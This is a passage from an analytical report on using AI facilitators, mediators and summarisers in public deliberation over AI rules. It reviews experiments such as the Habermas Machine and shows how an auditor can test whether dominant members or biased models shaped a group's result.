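Only the facilitator's playbook changes, not the model. The final version has 53 rules, many about when to stay silent. The facilitator should hold back while people are replying quickly, or when one member has just asked another a question. When it writes, it should ask one person one question. It should also favor questions over suggested numbers, because a number could anchor the group, as the repeated proposals may have done in the charity studies.

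On 736 moments from conversations the system had not learned from, the judge model scored the playbook's choices at 61.4% against the hand-written instructions, where 50% would be a tie. The same judge had guided the learning, so the result partly measures how well the system learned to make choices that the judge scores highly. Liu and colleagues had compared the judge with human raters and found agreement of 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

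They then tried the playbook in 462 new conversations among 154 groups. The facilitator wrote 29% fewer words than under the hand-written instructions and took 25% fewer turns. Participants reported less friction and anger (an average of 1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking (4.69, compared with 4.63). They felt about equally heard in both conditions. Groups reached a valid division of the money in 76.8% of negotiations, down from 84.6%, though chance could explain the fall.

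These comparisons are weaker than those in a randomised trial because the new groups took part later than the original groups and started with lower expectations of AI facilitators. Every group had a facilitator, so the trial cannot show that GUIDE is better than no facilitator. Members of the same group did give more similar ratings for comfort and friction. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a fairer experience, but three people can feel equally comfortable even when one of them makes the decision.

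### Coaching between meetings

Some organisers may prefer to keep AI out of the conversation and use it to prepare people. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, built a chatbot called Emily that passes comments between colleagues. After a meeting, Emily privately asks each person how it went, using data on who spoke and for how long. It forwards comments anonymously if their author approves. Before the next meeting, it shows each recipient the comments and asks them to set a goal, such as leaving more room for others, and to recall a time they fell short of it. The goal stays on that person's screen during the meeting.

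The researchers tested Emily with 28 people in seven groups whose members already knew one another. Each group completed a 25-minute task without Emily's coaching and then a different task with it. Participants said that Emily influenced how they took part, and they rated the second meeting higher on four of five aspects of quality. Speaking time also looked more balanced, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11 for the Gini coefficient). The paper's abstract states that the agent made speaking times more balanced, but seven groups are too few to establish that.

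The meeting without coaching always came first, so people may have shared the time better in the second because they had just practised working together, or because a questionnaire had made them think about doing so. In a further trial at a consulting firm, ten employees used Emily in real meetings, most of them between two people. Many declined to send comments and used the tool to reflect on their own behaviour. Junior staff saw more benefit than senior staff, so the people with the most power to change a meeting may have had the least interest in the tool.

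Google DeepMind researchers tested coaching on a larger scale in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study that 1,173 people completed in 391 groups of three. They discussed police use of facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or ending federal funding for public broadcasting. Before the discussion, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

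The table shows how opinions changed on a seven-point scale. The last column shows how much the distance between a group's two most extreme members narrowed, on average, during the discussion.

| Preparation | People who changed their rating before the discussion | Average change before the discussion | Average change over the whole study | Narrowing during the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
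| Written reflection | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| AI-guided reflection | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The chatbot affected when people changed their opinions, but not how much they changed them in total or in which direction opinions moved on average. Groups came closest together after AI-guided reflection, but Li and colleagues tested whether each of the three narrowings differed from zero, which does not show that they differed from one another.

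If participants change their views earlier, conversational dominance could decrease, since a talkative member may find it harder to sway someone who has already worked out a position privately. It also means that more of the change happens in conversation with the same model for every participant. That seems not to have harmed the overall balance of opinion with this neutral chatbot and these three subjects.

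The discussions also improved, by the researchers' measure. A model scored each message for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments, and about 62% of the groups that had used the chatbot scored above the median group that had watched the video. The benefit was clear only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. People who had talked to the chatbot also reported slightly more empathy for opponents than those who had written alone.

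The same model acted as the chatbot and scored the messages, so its scores may have favoured a style of argument it had just encouraged. Li and colleagues checked those scores against another model and against human ratings of 108 messages. The index also gives higher scores for explicit justification, and critics of "reasoned" speech would object that a hesitant story can contain as good a reason. One exploratory result is promising for less confident speakers, because AI-guided reflection raised scores among weak and strong contributors alike, whereas writing alone mainly raised the highest scores. But the results do not show whether quieter people spoke more or whether anyone listened to them.

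### What an AI facilitator could add to the problem

A language model could favour one side without stating an opinion. For example, a facilitator may argue for an alternative when agreement seems premature. If the model rates agreement as premature more often when that agreement conflicts with views it picked up in training, one side will face more challenges than the other. Each challenge would look reasonable by itself, so an organiser would notice the pattern only by comparing many groups.

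Models also differ, so the choice of model matters. In the first charity study, groups facilitated by Gemini gave more to an animal-welfare charity than people without a facilitator did. But every round in that study had a facilitator, so the comparison relies on people from the other study and is only weak evidence that Gemini leans toward that charity.

The biases of different human facilitators partly cancel out across groups, but copies of one model with the same instructions may all be biased in the same direction. Adding more groups would then make the result look more precise without removing the bias.

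Simple software can also repeat a bias. The Stanford platform gives every room the same list of arguments for a given agenda. Its prompts raise whichever listed argument the participants have neglected, even if they had a good reason to neglect it. The prompts cannot raise an argument that the organisers left off the list.

Facilitators can also crowd out the people they are supposed to help. In the first charity study, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three participants together wrote about 100. The more restrained facilitators in the second study still wrote about half of all the words. Human participation there fell only slightly, from 15 messages to 14, because people can type while a model is writing. In a spoken discussion, they would have to wait. Spoken at 150 words a minute, GPT-5 mini's contribution would take nearly four of the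 five minutes. These experiments with models in the group all used text, so they don't show that the same facilitator would work aloud in a citizens' assembly.

Participants may not object to a facilitator that talks a great deal and leaves influence as unequal as before. In the charity studies, people preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote far less. A developer that chose its facilitator by a satisfaction survey could therefore end up with such a facilitator. Participants who felt included would also have less reason to complain about the result. Organisers need to measure each speaker's share of the discussion, and whose proposals reach the final text, separately from how people felt.

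### When the model facilitates a discussion of its own rules

A developer that uses its own model to facilitate a public consultation on its AI specification has trained the facilitator to follow the rules that the group is supposed to judge. Developers may still find this choice natural, because the model is cheap for them to run and their staff know how to instruct it.

Suppose the current rule requires the model to recommend a doctor before it discusses drug doses. A participant argues that adults should get a direct answer. The model summarises this as "Adults should get a direct answer, along with advice to consult a professional." Out of a habit from training, it has added back the advice the participant was arguing against. The participant may not notice, or may accept the addition as a polite formality. If this happens in every group, the developer will find what looks like broad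 public support for its existing rule.

An AI facilitator's training could also limit which cases a group considers. People deciding how a model should respond to dangerous requests need examples of such requests. A facilitator trained to avoid repeating them could soften the examples or steer the group towards easier ones. The group would then approve a general principle without seeing the cases where it is hard to apply.

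The effect could build up. The developer would train its next model on the revised specification and might use that model to facilitate the next consultation. A slight tilt in the first discussion would then affect how the facilitator behaves in the second. By then the rule would also have a record of public approval, which would make it harder to challenge.

None of the experiments above had a model facilitate a discussion of its own rules, so the size of this effect is unknown. It might be small if the model only managed the speaking queue. One argument for involving the developer's model is that people should see how it behaves before they judge its rules. Organisers can meet that need by demonstrating the model to everyone before the discussion, and critics can help choose the examples.

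Using a competitor's model would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but a competitor may have similar rules and its own stake in what the public appears to want. A better choice is for the independent body that runs the discussion to run its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Li and colleagues used an open-weight model for their chatbot. The independent body could keep the same version throughout and publish the model's instructions, and the developer would have no access to the conversations while they were going on.

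### Scripts, audits and random assignment

The simplest protection is to limit what the software can write. The Stanford platform's prompts come from a prepared list, so critics of a developer can read every one before the event. Organisers could combine this with the method that Córdova and colleagues used. A model would still choose when to step in and what type of action to take, but the words would come from an approved script. The model then couldn't reword anyone's proposal, though it could still prompt one side more often. The script might also sound wooden, and it could lose some of the benefit, since the facilitators that improved decisions wrote messages to fit the conversation.

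Restating and summarising are the riskiest tasks for an AI facilitator because they replace a participant's words with a model's. Until there is better evidence, organisers have good reason to use software to manage the queue, keep time and prompt quiet members, and to leave summaries to the participants.

Audits can find some of the bias that remains when an AI facilitator follows a script. The software should record every message it sends or considers and withholds, along with the reason for each choice. GUIDE's responses already cite the rules behind them, which makes this easier, although a cited rule may not be the real cause of a model's choice. Auditors could also test the model on pairs of invented conversations that are identical except that the participants' positions are reversed. If it challenges agreement on a permissive rule twice as often as agreement on a strict one, the organisers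 should not use it.

An audit of a facilitator's messages cannot show how the group would have decided without them. To find out, organisers need to assign groups at random to different facilitators, including different models, trained people and software that only manages turns. The comparison needs the people and the turn-managing software because models that learned from similar text may share a leaning, which comparing only models would miss.

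Such a comparison needs many groups. Suppose the average opinions of groups typically vary by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an organiser wants to detect a shift of 0.055, the size of the largest one in the second charity study. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of groups for each facilitator is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² ÷ 0.055² ≈ 117

The organisers of a small assembly could run the comparison beforehand, with paid volunteers discussing the same questions in online groups. The organisers of a large online poll could build the comparison into the poll itself. Both should decide in advance what they will do if the facilitators lead groups to different answers, because a developer that chooses afterwards can pick the answer it prefers.

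## AI that drafts the group's statement

An organiser who doubts that any facilitator can restrain a dominant speaker could replace the conversation with an AI mediator, which collects each person's opinion in writing and drafts a statement for the whole group. Because participants don't speak to each other, nobody can interrupt or take up most of the speaking time.

An AI mediator that drafts a group's statement from privately written opinions has a great deal of power, because participants see only what it made of everyone's views. People who argue in a room hear one another and can check the minutes against their memory. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI's statement voting at least read some of one another's statements.

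### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with UK residents, usually in groups of five. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Members privately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
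2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winning statements.
5. Members rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects the group's initial statement.
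6. Each member privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system drafts revised statements using the opinions, the critiques and the initial statement. Members rank these, then choose between the best revised statement and the initial one.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares candidates two at a time. Suppose five people are ranking three rules for how a model should handle questions about drug doses: answer directly, answer after checking who the medicine is for, or send the user to a doctor first. Two members prefer a direct answer, then checking, then the doctor. Two rank them in the opposite order. The fifth prefers checking, then a direct answer. Only one person ranks checking first, but it wins because it beats each alternative by three votes to two.

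Suppose the fifth member is the woman whose father halved his pills. She tells that story without stating a rule, and the system wrongly predicts that she would rank the doctor first and checking second. Three of the five predicted rankings then favour the doctor over each alternative, so this one error changes the winner. Members later cast their own votes, but only on statements that won these predicted elections.

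In a later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the DeepMind team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warns that the system may misread people who struggle to express their views, and that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest showing participants its predictions and letting them correct mistakes. That would help, although someone who finds it hard to write an opinion may also find it hard to dispute a prediction.

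### What the experiments found

The article's total of 5,734 participants covers several experiments, and only 439 people took part in the comparison with human mediators.

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44% |
| Three main experiments | 1,692 in 349 groups | Agreement rose by about 8 points; members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time |
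| Revision with and without critiques | 245 in 50 groups | Members ranked statements higher when the machine had read their critiques |
| Reading without mediation | 372 in 75 groups | Agreement did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement rose, as in the main experiments |

The human mediators were participants whom the researchers picked at random, trained and paid a bonus for winning statements. Professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but group members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

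Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. According to the article's summary, judges also rated them higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, however, the ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Those two ratings matter most to an organiser worried about dominance.

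Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60. An average rise of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one person joining the majority of a three-to-two group in one of every five discussions. In one of the main experiments, the share of groups in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

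Agreement didn't rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so the machine did more than circulate opinions. The article describes this reading and rating as a direct exchange of views, but these participants could not question or answer one another. None of the experiments compared the machine with a live discussion.

Only the members of the virtual assembly were a demographically representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants that way. The assembly considered nine questions, and there was some evidence that opinions on five of them moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

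The researchers tested whether bias in the AI might explain such shifts. Groups whose AI-drafted statements favoured a proposal more strongly did not clearly shift further towards it. But this test, like the comparison of discussion leaders in São Tomé, could miss a bias that affected every group in the same way.

### Extra weight for the minority

A mediator that tries to maximise approval might simply write what most members want. To find out, Tessler and colleagues used software that converts text into numbers, and scored every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement with a proposal to agreement. They then estimated the weight, *w*, that the minority's opinions carried:

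statement's score ≈ *w* × (minority's average score) + (1 − *w*) × (majority's average score)

The minority here means the people on the smaller side of a question, whatever their race or education. They made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. That weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, giving each minority member about 1.4 times the weight of each majority member. If the minority's opinions scored 0 and the majority's scored 1, the group's statement would move from 0.71 to 0.64.

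The measure is rough, since the text scores accounted for only 41% of the variation in how members rated their own positions. The measure also doesn't show whether dissenters with little schooling gained as much as those who wrote well.

The extra weight can reasonably be seen as a correction, because people whose views were missing from the initial statement had more to criticise, and the revision answered them. Members chose the revised statement about two-thirds of the time, so many people in the majority must have accepted the changes. In the group discussing drug doses, a revision might keep the rule that the model should answer directly but add an exception for children, which would move the text towards the minority's view without taking much away from anyone else.

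However, the same weight is a distortion if a developer treats the statement as a measure of public opinion. A position that 29% of members hold would look as if 36% held it. Members' own opinions moved towards the majority on average, while the text moved away from it. A developer that read only the revised statement would underestimate support for the majority's position, so it should also ask for the members' final private ratings.

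Weighting opinions by headcount doesn't guarantee a good rule either. One person's objection may deserve no weight, or it may deserve to settle the matter, as a warning about fatal overdoses might. Readers can't tell from the estimated weight whether a revision responded to a strong argument or placated whoever complained.

Designers can also change how much the minority counts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that an earlier version of the system combined preferences in several ways, from counting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member. An independent body should choose among these methods before anyone writes an opinion.

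Larger groups create another problem for minorities. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, drafting a statement for each group, and then combining the statements in stages. People could inspect every stage, which is an advantage over asking a model to summarise 1,000 opinions at once. But if one person in ten holds a view and organisers spread those people evenly, each would be alone in a group. The view could disappear from all 100 statements before anyone noticed how many people shared it.

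A mediator can write several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system that writes a slate of statements, each expressing the clear position of one set of people. A developer could use a slate to see where people disagree, but somebody would still have to decide which position becomes the rule.

### What writing leaves unequal

Education and confidence still give some people an advantage when a group deliberates without speaking. *Reason Against the Machine* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2021), a review of 85 publications on the design of online deliberation platforms, cites gender, social status and knowledge as the main sources of unequal power in such deliberation.

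Members who write more may have an advantage. The Habermas Machine's limits allow one member to write twenty times as much as another. The voting rule gives their rankings equal weight, but the model drafts the candidate statements from the full text of every opinion, so a detailed opinion may shape more of the candidates. A lower word limit would reduce this advantage, but a skilled writer would still make better use of the space.

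*Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, points out that participants in AI-mediated deliberation must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. People with little free time, such as those who work long shifts or look after a child, may skip the critique, the stage at which minority views gained influence.

When members write their opinions privately at the same time, an early contributor can't influence everyone else's opening opinion, as they could in an online forum that shows posts in order. With the Habermas Machine, the initial group statement probably anchors the discussion instead, because everyone criticises the same text and the revisions build on it. If that text presents drug doses as a question of adult freedom, a member worried about children has to argue within that framing. Organisers could test for this effect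 by giving similar groups different initial statements.

Some participants will also ask a chatbot to help them write, and that can change what they appear to believe:

- In an essay experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher with heavy use of a language model than without one. If writers chose how heavily to use it, those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.
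- *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports a polarising effect instead. It was strongest when a model turned a writer's bullet points into a full paragraph.
- In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with AI suggestions covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone, and the topics tended to follow the assistant's slant.

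The direction of the change seems to depend on the task and the tool, so a mediator cannot simply correct for it. Losing topics may be the most serious effect for an AI specification, because the mediator cannot include a concern that nobody wrote down.

People also lose the chance to learn from one another. When the woman describes her father's mistake in a live discussion, somebody can ask what the website displayed and why he misunderstood it. Her answer might change the rule the group wants. In private mediation, the others hear her story only if the model includes it in the statement, and they can't ask her about it.

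Critics of the Habermas Machine have focused on this loss. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the design confines participants to writing and rating opinions in private, and puts too much value on agreement. He also points out that a language model generated the questions and the designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. A developer that used such a system for its own specification could control the agenda as well as the draft.

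Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine can produce. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also argues that Habermas himself did not want people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. These objections concern the machine's purpose, and Volpe did not rerun the experiments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in deliberation but also calls for research into how models can represent diverse views without producing a false consensus.

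Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust and empathy, but they reply that people may write more honestly when nobody else in the group can judge them. They add that participants in the 2024 experiments often reported learning about other viewpoints, and that a group statement can record where members differ as well as what they agree on. These replies are reasonable, but the participants who reported learning about other viewpoints were learning about the model's version of them.

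### Summarising a live discussion

Organisers could keep the conversation and use a model only to turn the transcript into draft rules. Speaking time then matters again, because a person who talks more gives the model more text to draw on.

Models do not treat all speakers in a transcript equally. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers scored how closely this matched the original speech.

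Most models neglected speakers in the middle of a debate when they received the whole debate at once. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published estimates imply a score of 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for one halfway through and 0.22 for the last. The effect was much weaker for GPT-5. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the bias.

A method with more steps worked better. A model first summarised each speech separately under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then combined the material under each heading and wrote the final summary from the results. For Claude Sonnet 4, the three scores became 0.38, 0.26 and 0.28. Combining material by heading seems important, because without that step the estimates for the two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, imply that the last speakers gained an even larger advantage.

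Other biases remained. The Claude models included more of what left-of-centre parties said. Summaries were less accurate for speakers of languages with less text online, even when the models worked from official English translations. Translation errors may explain part of that gap, and the scoring software may also be less reliable in those languages.

Cunningham and colleagues examined speaking order, language and party, but not how much each person said. The closest evidence on length comes from work on summarizing documents. *MODS* (2025) describes a system that questions each source separately before writing a summary, which prevents one document from dominating and increases the range of perspectives covered. The same approach might keep a talkative participant from dominating a group's statement, but a test on documents doesn't establish that.

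*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides more direct evidence on minority opinions and hesitant language. It tested how well 18 models summarized written opinions from US participants. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. A scoring model rated how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

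People who thought they were in the minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual also scored lower, by 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly formed comparison groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the lower scores.

Fewer than one in ten of these opinions belonged to both categories. Many people who felt they were in the minority held fairly common views but expressed them uncertainly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The researchers suggest that models overlook opinions like these because of how people word them. The critics make a similar complaint about how human listeners respond to "reasoned" speech.

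The scoring model is a weak point, however. Its ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and it may give hesitant opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. The study also found no meaningful effect of the order in which models read the opinions, although its introduction lists order bias among the findings. Short written answers may be easier to treat evenly than long speeches.

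### Ten speakers and two draft rules

Suppose ten people discuss drug doses for 40 minutes and speak 6,000 words in total. A retired lawyer speaks 2,400 of them, or 40%, and the other nine people speak 400 each.

| What the model should do | People | Words | Share of people | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 3, including the lawyer | 3,200 | 30% | 53% |
| Ask who will take the medicine and what else they take, then answer | 5 | 2,000 | 50% | 33% |
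| Send the user to a doctor first | 2 | 800 | 20% | 13% |

An AI that weights its summary by word count would draft "Answer questions about drug doses directly," while one that takes one point from each person would draft "Before answering a question about a drug dose, ask who will take the medicine and what else they are taking."

The difference would matter to a parent who asks for the usual dose of a painkiller without mentioning that it is for a four-year-old. A model that followed the word-count rule might give the adult dose, while one that followed the other rule would ask about the patient.

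Only half the group supports the rule about asking first, which is not a majority, but that rule would probably beat either alternative in a vote. If the people who want a direct answer prefer asking first to the doctor rule, asking first wins by eight votes to two. If the people who want the doctor rule prefer asking first to a direct answer, asking first wins by seven to three.

Language models don't simply count words, so their summaries would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Taking one point per person also doesn't remove any influence the lawyer had during the conversation. The two people who agree with him may have deferred to him, and their points would still count in full.

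The method can also drop an important exception that only one person raises. Imagine that one of the five who want the model to ask first also says that it should never help someone take a fatal amount. Nobody objects to this or repeats it, and the summary records only her main point. A report can mention one person's concern, but a rule must either include the exception or leave it out. Organisers should keep a separate list of proposed exceptions and have everyone vote on each one, however many people raised it.

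Each person should write or approve their own point before a model sorts the points by theme and drafts competing rules. The group can then vote privately on the drafts. The lawyer would have one point and one vote, and the woman who mentioned fatal doses would see her exception on the ballot in her own words.

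## Checking a finished process before using its output

A developer's staff may see only a list of recommendations from a public discussion and a note on how many people took part. Suppose 200 people met in twenty groups of ten and considered fifteen draft rules for an AI specification, including one on drug doses. Someone who wasn't there now has to decide whether dominant members shaped the result. Six tests can help if the organisers kept the right records. The results for these groups are invented to illustrate the tests.

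### Records to ask for

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Recordings or speaking logs | Measure floor shares and find out who proposed or opposed a rule |
| Private opinions before and after discussion, and final private ballots | Measure opinion domination and compare members' views with the group's text |
| Group assignments, with members' sex, education and other relevant traits | Compare members by status and check that the seating was random |
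| Facilitators' scripts and table assignments | Look for wording or a person that could have moved several groups |
| Every draft, with its date and editor | Find out when a clause appeared, changed or vanished |

Organisers have to plan for most of these records before the event. DemocracyNext's *Assembly Member Questionnaire*, which comes from the OECD's 2021 evaluation guidelines, is meant for the end, but it marks some questions that organisers could also ask at the beginning. An auditor needs members' answers from both times to questions about the rules themselves.

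Even a well-funded process can fail to produce the data needed for this check. Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI had transcripts, questionnaires before and after, and a control group. But Goyal and colleagues could not match the transcripts cleanly to the survey questions, so they had to study the link between speech and opinion in an event about other subjects. An assembly is also harder to check because its rules haven't been written when members arrive, so members can't rate them at the start. Organisers can ask members to rate the draft rules privately just before and after the final discussion, but those ratings will miss any earlier influence over which drafts got that far.

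Recording an in-person deliberation is feasible. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a three-day assembly on campus sustainability at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nineteen students wore personal microphones, which produced over 40 hours of audio and transcripts with 6,300 speaking turns.

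Published accounts of assemblies on AI can contain far less. For the Swiss assembly, the EPFL AI Center published the assembly's composition, the daily programme, the approved wording and averages from an exit survey. Its final report has no speaking times, vote counts or earlier drafts, so an outsider could not use it to run any of the six tests. Members rated their satisfaction with the report at 10.4 out of 11 and the neutrality of the facilitation at 10.1, but these good scores do not measure influence.

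Whoever commissions an evaluation can ask for more. *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025) assessed an assembly for Liverpool City Region's Civic Data Cooperative. A contract for such an evaluation could require the organisers to give the evaluators every record in the table. Organisers could then publish the results by attaching the audit to a "system card", a standard description of a process. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample card for an imaginary UK assembly of 100 people on AI persuasion.

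### Floor share by status

Suppose four of the ten members in each group are graduates. If everyone spoke equally, each person would do 10% of the talking. But if graduates average 13% each and the others 8%, the graduates together do 52% of the talking.

The auditor should calculate this gap separately for each group and then average the results. If the gap has a standard deviation of 6 points across the twenty groups, the standard error of the average is 6 ÷ √20, or about 1.3 points. An average gap of 5 points is almost four standard errors from zero, so twenty groups are plenty to detect it.

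Auditors can also compare how long individual members spoke. Archibeque and colleagues flag any pair in which one member speaks at least twice as long as the other. They chose that threshold partly for convenience, and even the more equal of their two student groups had three such pairs. A group of ten contains 45 pairs, so some will nearly always meet the threshold. It is therefore more useful for choosing which recordings to listen to than for failing a group. If there is no speaking log, auditors can time the speakers from video, as Archibeque and colleagues did with free software for studying animal behaviour.

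### Opinion domination in one assembly

Twenty groups and fifteen rules give 300 group-issue pairs. Suppose 165 of them, or 55%, moved towards the graduates' starting opinions. If each pair were independent and equally likely to move either way, the standard error would be:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.029

The result is 0.05 ÷ 0.029, or about 1.7 standard errors above half. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in twelve, so the auditor cannot tell 55% from an even split.

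Pairs from the same group are not really independent, and statisticians allow for this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of rules per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same group. With fifteen rules per group, a correlation of only 0.07 gives a design effect of about 2. The 300 pairs then contain as much information as 150 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error grows from about 6 points to 8. The true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 63%, a range that includes both slight resistance to the graduates and substantial domination by them.

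To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780 independent pairs

A design effect of 2 doubles the required sample to about 1,560 pairs, or 104 groups discussing fifteen rules each. With only twenty groups, the chance of detecting domination would reach 80% only if the true rate were about 61%. For an assembly of forty people in five groups, the margin of error would be about 16 points, so data from one assembly usually cannot prove that it was free of domination.

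Adding groups helps more than asking about more rules. If the correlation stays at 0.07, thirty rules in twenty groups are equivalent to about 200 independent pairs, while fifteen rules in forty groups are equivalent to about 300. A narrow definition of advantage also leaves less data, because groups with no members who fit it drop out. Kim had 460 pairs in all, but only 204 for the narrowest category, educated white men.

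The auditor should also calculate the average size of the movement, which one assembly can estimate more usefully. If D typically varies by 0.1 between pairs, the margin of error around its average is about 0.016, even with a design effect of 2. An average of 0.01 would then rule out a general pull towards the graduates of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not strong domination in a few groups.

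### Private ballots against the group's text

Each member's final ballot should list the group's text alongside its main rivals, without the names of those who proposed them. Suppose one group's text would have the model answer questions about drug doses directly, but only four of the group's ten members choose that option in private. Members may have gone along with it in public, or the text may be a compromise that was few people's first choice. Asking members to rank the options and mark any they could not accept helps tell these explanations apart.

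A mismatch strongly suggests a problem, but a match is only limited reassurance, since someone who came to believe the lawyer because of his profession will vote for his rule sincerely.

The auditor should also break the ballots down by status. Suppose that across the twenty groups, 68 of the 80 graduates (85%) and 66 of the 120 other members (55%) support the direct-answer rule. Overall support would be 67%, a comfortable majority that hides a 30-point gap between graduates and other members. The earlier private ratings would show whether the gap was there from the start or developed during the discussion.

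### Parallel groups

If the organisers seated people at random and asked every group to write a rule on the same question, each group is a partial repeat of the others. Suppose 17 of 20 groups decide that the model should ask who will take the medicine before it answers. No single talkative person could have caused that agreement. If instead nine groups choose a direct answer, seven choose asking first and four choose sending the user to a doctor, the rule depends heavily on who was in each group.

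The auditor can then check whether the graduates' starting opinions predict each group's choice. Suppose most graduates initially favoured a direct answer in eight of the nine groups that chose one, but in only three of the other eleven. A pattern this uneven would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. Before concluding that the graduates swayed those eight groups, the auditor must check whether the other members had also favoured a direct answer from the start.

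Agreement between groups can also mislead if a shared briefing, script or AI facilitator pushed them all the same way, or if graduates held the same view at every table.

This comparison is not possible within the Swiss assembly, because each of its five working groups took a different issue. Separate assemblies can be compared more loosely. Davies (2024), in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, reports that 60 randomly selected Belgians produced nine key messages, many of which resembled the findings of a People's Panel on AI held in Britain the year before. That resemblance makes it less likely that one forceful person invented the shared themes, but two panels can agree on broad messages more easily than on the exact wording of a rule.

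### Tracing each clause

A clause history shows who proposed each part of a rule, who objected and when the wording changed. For one group's rule on drug doses, it might look like this:

| Clause | Proposed by | Opposed by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question directly | A retired lawyer | Two members | Stayed in every draft |
| Ask first who will take the medicine | A woman whose father halved his pills | The lawyer | Became "may ask" in the third draft |
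| Never help someone take a fatal amount | Another woman | Nobody | Vanished from the third draft, with no recorded reason |

The auditor should first address the missing exception for fatal doses, since no argument explains its removal. The auditor should ask the editor what happened and put the exception back to a vote.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a language model to find 488 suggestions in the MIT transcripts. The students turned their ideas into 29 draft recommendations, and 16 passed with at least 80% support. The researchers then examined the 100 suggestions furthest in meaning from any recommendation. They judged 13 to be distinct, practical ideas that the drafts had missed, but could not establish why they were left out. An auditor could check whether ideas like these came mainly from less advantaged members, although 13 ideas are enough to detect only an extreme pattern.

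The transcripts also helped to explain changes of mind. A recommendation that MIT should sell its investments in fossil fuels passed a preliminary vote but failed the final one. One student withdrew support after an expert pointed out how little of the university's endowment was involved. Of the six others who withdrew support, three said their opinion had changed and three said the assembly's central question had affected how they voted. Someone who saw only the final list might conclude that the students had never much liked the idea, and would not know that an outside expert had given a reason against it, which is different from a classmate pressing the others until they gave in.

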